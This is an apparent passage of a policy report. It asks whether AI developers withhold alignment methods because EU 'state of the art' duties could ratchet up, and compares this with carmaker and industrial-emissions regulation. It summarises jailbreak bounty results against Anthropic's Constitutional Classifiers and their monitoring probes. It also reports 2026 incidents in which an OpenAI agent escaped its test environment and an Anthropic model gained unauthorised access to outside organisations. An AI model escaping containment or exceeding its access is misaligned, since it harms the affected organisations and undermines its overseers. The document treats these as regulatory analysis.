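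The agreement would have benefited the companies even if legislators had promised never to change the limit. Larger tanks cost money and take up space, and drivers dislike frequent refills. The agreement let the companies avoid both large tanks and frequent refills without the risk that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car. Fear of regulation is a particularly poor explanation for the agreement on refill ranges, because the distance between refills matters to drivers but would show a legislator little about how clean a car could be. The Commission did not have to establish why the companies colluded, and it gave no motive in its letter. Saving money and avoiding competition are enough to explain everything the letter describes, and fear of a stricter limit is at most an additional reason.

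### Why firms would need an agreement

A firm gains little by concealing a technique if a competitor reveals it. In the earlier example, five firms each reveal a technique with probability 0.2, so there is a 67% chance that at least one does. Under the condition that Real described, nobody may release a device unless all agree. If the five firms adopted that condition and each independently agreed to release with the same probability of 0.2, the chance of release would fall to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

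Sharing patents free of charge also weakens a firm's incentive to seek stricter standards that would raise its rivals' costs, because shared know-how removes the firm's lead over them. General Motors developed the crankcase device, but every carmaker could use it without paying royalties, so a stricter standard based on it would not have earned General Motors licence fees from its rivals.

Even so, the agreements did not make every company act alike. Outside suppliers developed the exhaust devices that the carmakers had called impossible. Chrysler insisted on modifying engines while others favoured add-on devices. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* claims that BMW's tanks and ranges were always well above the agreed levels, and that the Commission recognised this. BMW has an obvious interest in saying so, but when cleaner cars attract customers, one would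 expect a member to quietly do better than the agreement allows.

### How far competition law can prevent it

Immunity for the first company to confess makes joint withholding riskier, because any member could report the others. Daimler confessed and avoided a fine, while its two partners paid €875 million between them. The American carmakers had much less to fear, since they paid no fine under the decree and the later claims against them failed. Neither outcome gives a company a reason to reveal a technique it has withheld on its own.

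Authorities also have to leave room for useful cooperation. The European Commission chose not to pursue the German carmakers for jointly developing the software platform that controls the dose of urea solution, because each company still adapted it to its own cars. It also accepted a standard filler neck, which lets drivers use any bottle or pump. It did not object when the carmakers focused joint development on liquid urea systems, since each could still develop other technologies alone.

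Joint lobbying is harder to deal with. The Commission took no action against the carmakers' common position on future emission laws because it was limited to influencing legislation, but warned them not to use it to coordinate their behaviour in the market. Competitors can therefore lawfully agree to tell legislators that a stricter limit is premature, even if one of them has a car that could meet it. The 1982 American decree addressed part of this problem. It allowed carmakers to file joint statements with regulators but prohibited them from agreeing not to file separate ones, so a company with better technology could contradict its own trade association.

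## How AI law ties safety duties to the state of the art

The EU's rules for cement kilns and car exhausts lead to numerical limits that officials can check by measurement, but no law sets a comparable number for how well an advanced AI model must behave. The EU expects AI developers to keep up with good methods, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how good those methods have to be. The Code's wording largely determines how revealing a better alignment method affects a developer's own duties and those of its competitors.

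The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. The Code always treats four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Alignment methods matter most for loss of control.

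Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025). A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act by other means.

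### Three levels of method

The glossary in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in a copy hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has three levels of method. Best practice is what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art is more advanced than best practice and means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". "More innovative" methods rank above the state of the art, but the glossary doesn't define them separately.

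Suppose five developers check whether their models could carry out a cyberattack by simply asking them to try, and all five accept this as the best test, which makes it best practice. A university group then publishes a better test, which first retrains the model to stop refusing, and finds abilities that the simple test missed. The new test is state of the art even if no developer uses it yet, and it becomes best practice once all five accept it as the best test.

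The developers can keep the new test from becoming best practice by refusing to accept it. They would not find this hard to coordinate, since the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But they gain little by agreeing to ignore a published test, because the state of the art doesn't depend on their acceptance.

Read literally, the definitions also create a ratchet. If every developer adopts the state of the art and accepts it as best, it becomes best practice, and they all have to find something better. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, interprets the Code's first commitment as requiring developers to "meet and exceed" best practice. Developers could not meet this requirement if nobody had invented anything better. The Code is meant to be interpreted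 in a way that serves its purpose of managing risk, so a regulator would probably accept the best known method until a better one appeared.

### What the recitals add

The Code often requires "appropriate" measures, which may come from any of the three levels. Recital (a), part of the introductory text that guides interpretation, states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a developer can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Few developers could conclusively rule out loss of control for a highly capable model, so this exception would rarely let them use less advanced alignment techniques. They have more room to argue from the word "often" and from a separate recital that makes the duties proportionate to the risk.

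Recital (f) covers innovation. If a developer demonstrates that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient, others should recognise the method as advancing the state of the art and as "meriting consideration for wider adoption". This resembles the way a better burner enters a BREF, but it is much weaker because "consideration" doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the method, and the Code doesn't specify who should consider it or when.

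The recital's efficiency test also affects which methods a developer might fear revealing. If an alignment method achieves the same safety with less computing power, competitors may be glad to copy it, and a developer would hide it mainly to keep the savings. By contrast, a method that makes a model safer but doubles its training cost could impose a heavy new duty on everybody. Such a method doesn't fit that sentence of recital (f), though it might still count as state of the art under the glossary.

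### Where the Code requires the state of the art

The Code demands the state of the art for some tasks and only appropriate measures for others.

| Subject | Quality required |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework, the developer's overall plan for managing systemic risk | State of the art |
| Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | At least state of the art |
| Capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do | At least state of the art |
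| Tests of whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art |
| Safety mitigations, including alignment methods | Appropriate |
| Security against theft or leaks of a model | Appropriate, using specific measures or equivalents |

The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Of the four duties in Article 55, only the duty to evaluate models mentions the state of the art. Measure 5.1 of the Code, which covers safety mitigations, gives examples such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse some requests, and preventing the model from subverting other mitigations. A developer doesn't have to use all of them, but its mitigations must be appropriate and sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them.

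The Code therefore covers alignment methods less directly than evaluation methods. It covers them through recital (a) and through the framework, which must describe in general terms the mitigations a developer uses or plans. A framework that relied on obsolete alignment methods might not qualify as state of the art, but a high-level description may not reveal that the methods are obsolete.

Better tests can also make an old alignment method inadequate. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and the best available test gets past the training in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A competitor then publishes a test that succeeds in 50 of every 1,000. The developer has to use a test at least that good and include the worse result in its next report to the regulator. It may then have to improve its alignment method, even though no one has revealed a better one.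 A developer with weak alignment methods thus has a reason to withhold better tests.

How much mitigation a model needs depends first on its developer's own criteria for acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory sets these criteria, justifies them in its framework and applies them with a safety margin. It may not release a model that fails them. As CSET points out, setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to relax them just before a release, but different companies can still accept different levels of risk.

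A comparable rule for the cement industry would make each plant measure its exhaust with the best instruments but let it propose its own emission limit. A plant would have some reason to hide a better burner, because an official might use it to argue that the proposed limit was too loose. But one plant's result would not automatically lower the limit for the others.

### What developers must disclose

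Developers have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, far more than they tell the public. Before a signatory releases a model, Measure 7.3 requires it to report every safety mitigation it has implemented and the limitations of each, and to outline new mitigations it intends to use in future versions. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Under Measure 10.1, developers must also keep a more detailed description of the mitigations and provide it on request.

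The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Measure 10.2 lets developers remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their mitigations less effective. CSET criticises these limits because they leave outsiders little opportunity to scrutinise a company's safety practices. These limits also let a developer obey the Code while hiding an alignment method from its competitors, as long as it tells the AI Office.

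A signatory that used a better method and left it out of its report to the AI Office would be breaking its commitments. But the report covers only mitigations that the developer has implemented or intends to implement. If researchers find a promising alignment method and managers reject it because of its cost, the report need not mention it. Under the Code, developers are also supposed to keep a record of key decisions on risk. The AI Office could argue that this was one of them, but it would have to know enough to ask. The Seville office has the same difficulty with an unused pilot plant.

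Outside evaluators can reveal how well a secret method works. After releasing a model, signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. By running the same dangerous tasks on both, an evaluator can estimate how much the mitigations achieve without learning how they work. In the Seville process, measuring how much pollutant enters and leaves a filter serves the same purpose. The developer can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

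Researchers have to rely mostly on public documents to learn which practices companies already accept among themselves. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. CSET, by contrast, judged that the final Code goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be right, since a company's policy may mention a practice that the company follows only loosely. If acceptance determines best practice, it matters a good deal whether regulators look at what developers publish or at what they do.

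### Whether a secret method can be state of the art

A technique can count as BAT only if operators have reasonable access to it. The Code's definition of the state of the art has no such condition and no cost test. An unpublished alignment method could therefore be at "the forefront of relevant research", and the AI Office might know about it from the developer's report.

It would still be hard to hold a competitor to that method, because a company can't adopt something it has never heard of and the AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential. Suppose the AI Office accused company B of falling behind a method that company A had reported in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a copy of the procedural rules that took effect in August 2026, indicates that B's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read A's documents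 after agreeing to strict conditions, but B's own employees would see only a redacted version. B might then have to defend itself for not using a method that its engineers still couldn't read about.

More plausibly, the state of the art includes only methods that other developers could reasonably have learned about. On that reading, secrecy protects a developer against an industry-wide ratchet, much as a firm can keep its burner out of BAT by refusing to license it. Secrecy protects less against an own-target ratchet. If A dropped the method from its next model to save money, the AI Office would see the change in A's report and could ask why the cheaper mitigation was still appropriate.

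A could also publish its results but not its method. Competitors would learn that a much lower rate of misbehaviour is possible, and the AI Office could ask them what they were doing to achieve it. They might be unable to copy A, but they would find it harder to argue that nobody could do better.

### Compared with best available techniques

The Code and the EU's industrial-emissions rules both aim to keep requirements in line with technical progress, but they go about it very differently.

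| Step | BAT for industrial plants | State of the art for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | The Seville office, through a common questionnaire to many plants | Each developer, which evaluates its own model and reports to the AI Office |
| Who decides | A working group negotiates, member states vote and the Commission adopts | Each developer at first, though the AI Office can challenge its judgement |
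| How often | About every eight years, with four more years to comply | At least every 12 months for the framework, and usually every six for reports on the most capable models |
| What becomes binding | Emission ranges that authorities turn into permit limits | The AI Act's general duties, without a list of required alignment methods |

The Code assigns nobody to compare all developers' alignment methods and publish the best. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, but only to help companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel's members serve renewable 24-month terms and mostly work in academia, with others from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk by a simple majority,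 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Industry helps to write BREFs but has no comparable place on the panel.

The list of security measures is the part of the Code that most resembles a BREF. It names techniques such as multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, and developers that depart from it must achieve the same objectives another way. Inventing a better form of encryption doesn't by itself change the list, but the Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which could extend it or add a similar list for alignment.

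Because the state of the art has no fixed review date, a better method could affect other developers within months of publication. In the earlier example of a firm considering whether to shelve a technique, the expected cost of revealing it was about €23 million if the duty took four years to arrive. It would be about €41 million if the duty arrived after one year.

But a duty is also less likely if no official has to decide which methods developers must use. The firm would do better to reveal its technique if the chance of a duty were below about one in four with a one-year wait, or one in three with a four-year wait. The Code's vague wording about alignment may well keep the chance below one in four, at least until the AI Office starts naming methods.

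### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for developers of advanced models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A separate law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026.

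Only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand information, test a model, require mitigations, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

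The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss with a developer how to improve its practices. A ratchet could work through these conversations even if the AI Office never issued a formal decision. An official who has read about an effective mitigation in one company's report may ask another company why its results are worse, without revealing the source.

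The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. The Commission also sent them guidance on conducting external evaluations. In July it had consulted experts from 19 organisations on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Officials have thus started to define good evaluation, where the Code's demands are strongest, before defining good alignment.

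Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led the AI Office to ask more specific questions. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said formal investigations could follow.

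The AI Office also asked the companies what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Based on the answers, officials could come to expect similar changes from other developers. This gives the companies some reason to be careful about what they describe as feasible, but they also need to convince the regulator that they have fixed the problem.

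It is unclear how much laboratory work the Act covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers believe the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. The Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but developers sign it voluntarily. If the lawyers are right, a developer might keep an alignment method outside the Act by using it only on experimental models, just as an industrial firm can stop developing a technique at the pilot stage.

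The AI Office may also lack the staff to compare alignment methods closely. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office with few experts is more likely to rely on what developers say is possible, so developers gain more from concealment and selective disclosure.

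### Best practice and custom in US law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as quoted by METR. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also refer to best practice.

Under a standard based on consensus, a developer has less to fear from revealing a better method, because the standard doesn't change until other developers accept the method. Such a standard also makes it harder for the developer to raise its rivals' costs. The first BREFs may have worked similarly, if working groups did set emission levels near the industry average. California only requires a developer to explain how it approaches best practices, although the developer must then follow the framework it has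 published.

In negligence cases, American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence, so they can demand more than an industry's consensus. The leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have picked up the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

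An AI developer could therefore be liable for an accident even if it used the same alignment methods as everyone else. A victim's lawyers might point to a better method that a competitor had published. This creates a ratchet, because one company's publication can become evidence against the others. The lawyers might also demand the developer's internal documents and find a better method that it had tested and shelved. This makes it risky to leave a good method unused, but it may also encourage a company not to look for one.

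The law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that courts' reliance on custom discourages innovation. A company that follows the usual practice has a ready defence if something goes wrong, while one that tries an unconventional method, even a safer one, has to persuade a judge or jury that departing from custom was reasonable. In their view, this taxes innovators and subsidises imitators. This deterrent differs from the ratchet because it can discourage a company from using a new method even if nobody would ever require it of others.

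The two deterrents need different remedies. If the law gives less weight to custom, an innovator takes less risk by departing from it, but its competitors can also rely less on custom when a better method appears. The EU Code moves in this direction by expressly accepting methods that go beyond the state of the art, if the developer can justify its choice, and by treating some of them as candidates for wider adoption.

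## Whether frontier AI developers have reason to withhold alignment methods

A regulator can't require a better alignment method, and a court can't fault a developer for not using one, unless they know the method exists. Whether a developer gains by withholding a method depends on much the same conditions as it does for a cement works with a new burner, but some of those conditions apply differently in AI.

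### What a better method costs

A safeguard that checks every answer uses more computing power. If it also blocks harmless requests, it annoys customers. Extra training and testing can delay a release, which matters to companies competing to be first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the main scenario, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and a developer needs 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If an alignment method took five percentage points of computing power from capability research, the second model would arrive about 18 days later under Gan's formula. These are scenario figures, not estimates for any real company.

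Gan's developers compete for a commercial prize, so such a delay makes a developer less likely to win if only that developer is delayed, but doesn't change anyone's chances if they all share it. A developer that has already decided to use an expensive method therefore has a reason to want it required of everyone. A developer that would rather not use the method has the usual ratchet motive to stay silent about it.

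Many alignment methods also improve the product. Training a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers makes it more helpful as well as better behaved, and developers would do it even if no law required it. A legal duty to use such a method would add almost no burden, so developers who hide its details are probably protecting a commercial advantage. The ratchet matters for methods that make a model safer but slower, more expensive or less useful.

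### Who else can see or copy it

Users notice when a filter blocks them, and they can test its limits. A training method is harder to detect from outside, because two models may behave alike after quite different training. A developer can therefore keep an alignment method secret while using it, as a factory can with a process change, which makes withholding the method more attractive. A developer that has signed the Code would still have to report the method to the AI Office once the method was in use.

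Employees who move to a competitor also take what they know with them. A 2026 paper on one of Anthropic's safeguards lists 29 authors, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A developer might keep the details of a method secret for some time, but it would struggle to keep the general idea from its rivals for the ten years that a brickworks might wait for a new emission limit.

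How much a duty would burden rivals depends on whether its cost is fixed or grows with use. Suppose an alignment method requires a research team that costs €50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns €50 billion, and 5% for one that earns €1 billion. If the method instead adds the same percentage to the cost of every answer, it burdens all developers about equally. A large developer is therefore more likely to gain, as Puller's leader does, from a duty whose cost is fixed.

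Companies that release their models for anyone to download might be unable to meet a duty to filter every answer, because a downloader can run the model without the filter. Alignment training at least remains in the downloaded model until somebody retrains it. A leading company that sells access to a closed model would therefore have more to gain from promoting filters than from promoting alignment training.

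It is also uncertain whether a regulator would require a particular method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and reports that some new safety practices conflict with established risk management. An official can't easily insist on a method when experts disagree about whether it works, so a developer takes less risk by revealing one. But a convincing demonstration could also have more influence than it would in the cement industry, because the official would have little else to cite.

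### A danger that competitors share

A catastrophe caused by one company's AI model might ruin all the developers, which gives each of them a reason to share alignment methods. This reason has no close parallel in the pollution cases, since cement works can go on selling cement after another works has an accident.

Gan's scenario has three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, or 0.46 from each developer. Suppose one developer finds an alignment method that halves the hazard from any company that uses it. If it keeps the method secret, H falls to 1.16 and the probability to about 69%. If all three use it, H falls to 0.69 and the probability to 50%. Gan also considers a 25% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 21% with secrecy and 13% with sharing.

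The inventor gets most of this protection only if it shares the method, whatever the law requires. But it has to weigh the protection against any commercial lead the method provides, and its rivals may respond to the lower danger by developing faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the firms' maximum speed. If the firms get ahead of it, both face a disaster that would end their profits. Let G be the yearly growth in each firm's profit if both go at full speed, r the discount rate, and λ the yearly rate of disaster, which is constant in the simplest case. Starting level with safety, the two options are worth, per euro of current yearly profit:

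race together: 1/(r − G + λ)

keep pace with safety research: 1/(r − gG)

Firms do better to keep pace with safety research than to develop at full speed when the yearly rate of disaster, λ, is greater than (1 − g)G. Here G is the yearly growth in profits at full speed, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. If G is 20% and g is one half, the threshold is 10% a year. If sharing alignment methods raises g to three-quarters, the threshold drops to 5%.

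Both firms may still race at intermediate levels of risk if each expects the other to. The model also takes the speed of safety research as given, so it can't be used to predict whether a firm would pay to increase it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A paper about aligning an unreleased model may disclose what that model can do. A developer might withhold such a paper to protect its lead, without considering regulation.

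### A costly safeguard that Anthropic published

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the clearest case of a developer revealing both a safeguard and its drawbacks. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its limits. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One screens the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

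The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. Running the model with these classifiers took 23.7% more computing power, and refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

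Sharma and colleagues concluded that a strong defence could also be practical, and a regulator looking for an available technique could have quoted them. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the added cost of running the system had made it less practical to deploy. A duty to match the 2025 system would have cost a developer that spends €1 billion a year on running its models another €237 million a year.

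The newer system is much cheaper because it reuses calculations the model makes anyway. A simple detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra computing cost at roughly 1%, or €10 million a year for the same developer.

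Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs along the way.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
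| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in costs is more certain than the improvement in protection. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first design and two, five and one in the other three. These last counts are so small that luck could explain some of the difference between them. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic evaluated its own work. Experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks for the third design that worked on all the questions, although this took considerable effort.

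The second design was about twice as hard to break as the first and needed 50% more computing power. A rule requiring developers to match the most robust system anyone had demonstrated would therefore have raised every developer's costs, and a developer that feared such a ratchet would withhold this kind of result. Anthropic published it, though only in the same paper as the cheaper replacements.

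The timing of the 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues is better evidence. It appeared in January, while the EU's experts were still drafting the Code, and a developer worried about new duties had good reason to wait until July. But Anthropic could hardly have kept the system secret after inviting hundreds of outsiders to attack it, and its own safety policy had committed it to work on this kind of protection. The paper omits some details for security, which is a sensible precaution against attackers but would not justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

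The case concerns a safeguard whose effects users can see, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic, or any other developer, has an unpublished alignment method that makes a model safer but somewhat less capable.

### A watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI has come closest of any developer to leaving a finished protective technique unused. The technique is a text watermark, which slightly changes how often a model chooses certain words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it and estimate whether the model wrote the text. Watermarking helps people identify a model's output but has no effect on the model's goals, so it isn't an alignment method.

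In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company had discussed the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year.

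The reported reason was commercial. In a survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark. But people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one in a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, according to internal documents cited in the report that Willison (2024) quotes.

OpenAI gave different reasons. In a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called its watermarking method highly accurate but easy to defeat, for example by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low rate of false alarms would add up over large volumes of text. At 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written essays it checked.

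Researchers at Google DeepMind, by contrast, published their text watermark, SynthID-Text, in the journal *Nature* in October 2024. They tested it on nearly 20 million answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and released the code for others to use. So fear of losing users did not stop every large developer from sharing its method, although Google also sells many products besides a chatbot.

The AI Act had come into force three days before OpenAI's update. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Megfelelhetne az OpenAI az uniós szabványoknak, de a vállalat retteg* (2024), an article on the Hungarian news site Economx that cited Euractiv, pointed out at the time that OpenAI already had a tool that could help it comply.

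A ratchet motive is possible, because the details of the duty were still open and releasing an accurate watermark would have helped show that marking text was feasible. But although OpenAI did not deploy the tool, it told the public that the tool existed and described it as highly accurate. A company trying to keep a technique out of the state of the art would be unlikely to disclose that.

OpenAI's handling of images is also evidence against the ratchet explanation. Article 50 covers both images and text, so a company that feared proving feasibility to legislators would have had the same reason to withhold marking methods for both. Yet by May 2024, OpenAI was already attaching origin information to every image from its DALL·E 3 model and offering researchers a detector that recognised about 98% of those images. Fear of losing customers would have been a stronger reason to withhold the text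 watermark, since many people submit or publish ChatGPT's text as their own. OpenAI said it had started with images and sound because they carried higher risks, which would also explain the difference.

### What changed when the law required a watermark

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) calls AI companies' moves a "regulatory-driven turn". In a note dated 5 October on *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said it was extending its marking to text in the EU, also to comply with the Act.

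OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, is less reliable on short or edited passages. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that, with false alarms held to 1%, the detector finds the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. In a separate test on longer passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%. In 2024, OpenAI said its earlier method was effective against small changes such as paraphrasing but weaker against wholesale rewording or translation. The new figures, also from OpenAI, are consistent with its broader objection that users can remove a text watermark fairly easily, but it decided to deploy one once the law required it.

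A company that watermarks alone sends reluctant users to its competitors, but those users have few places left to go when every provider has to watermark. EU law therefore removed the reported reason for withholding the tool. OpenAI turns the watermark on by default only in the EU, where its rivals have the same duty, and leaves it off elsewhere. This is what we would expect if fear of losing users was the real obstacle. Anthropic, however, decided to mark Claude's output worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports.

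A ratchet could still develop. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the member states' AI Board concluded that no single technique can yet meet all of the Act's requirements for marking, so a separate code on AI-generated content asks companies to combine several. A company that invented a watermark that survives rewording could change that conclusion for all providers, and cost alone does not exempt them. OpenAI does not seem to be hiding its progress for this reason, since it has published test results and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, intends to make the technology open source. It also adopted Google's SynthID for its images in May 2026 and for audio in July.

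### Google DeepMind's limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They attributed the changes to competition. Google had published the research behind today's language models in 2017, and its rivals had built products on it.

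Accounts partly conflict on whether the stricter rules covered safety work. A Google DeepMind employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to respond. In the same month, Google DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI, so it had not stopped publishing safety research in general.

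Neither account mentions a legal duty. If the embargo did delay an alignment paper, the most likely explanation would be competition, followed by a wish to avoid embarrassment. Either way, a regulator would see the paper six months late. That delay could unintentionally weaken a safety standard, just as a trade secret can keep a burner from being listed as a best available technique.

Developers also published some safety work jointly in 2025. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations urged companies to preserve their ability to read the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. This record is hard to reconcile with a general policy of withholding safety work.

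Counting safety papers would not show whether companies withhold alignment methods. A company might publish 40 papers on methods that are cheap to adopt and withhold the one that would double its training costs. Another might publish very little because it does very little safety research. To detect a ratchet effect, one would need to know which methods each company had tested and compare how often it published the expensive ones and the cheap ones.

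### Sharing among competitors

Developers can also share a method with each other without publishing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses in their models. If one member finds a jailbreak that also works on other models, it can warn the rest before attackers use it.

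This removes some of the advantage of secrecy, because a method that all the members know is harder to hide from a regulator. But it also creates a group of competitors who discuss safety in private, much as the American carmakers did from 1955. If the government's allegations were true, the carmakers' agreement was harmful because the companies had promised not to act or publish alone. The Forum's announced agreement contains no such promise, and its members still publish separately.

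### Policies that let a developer do less

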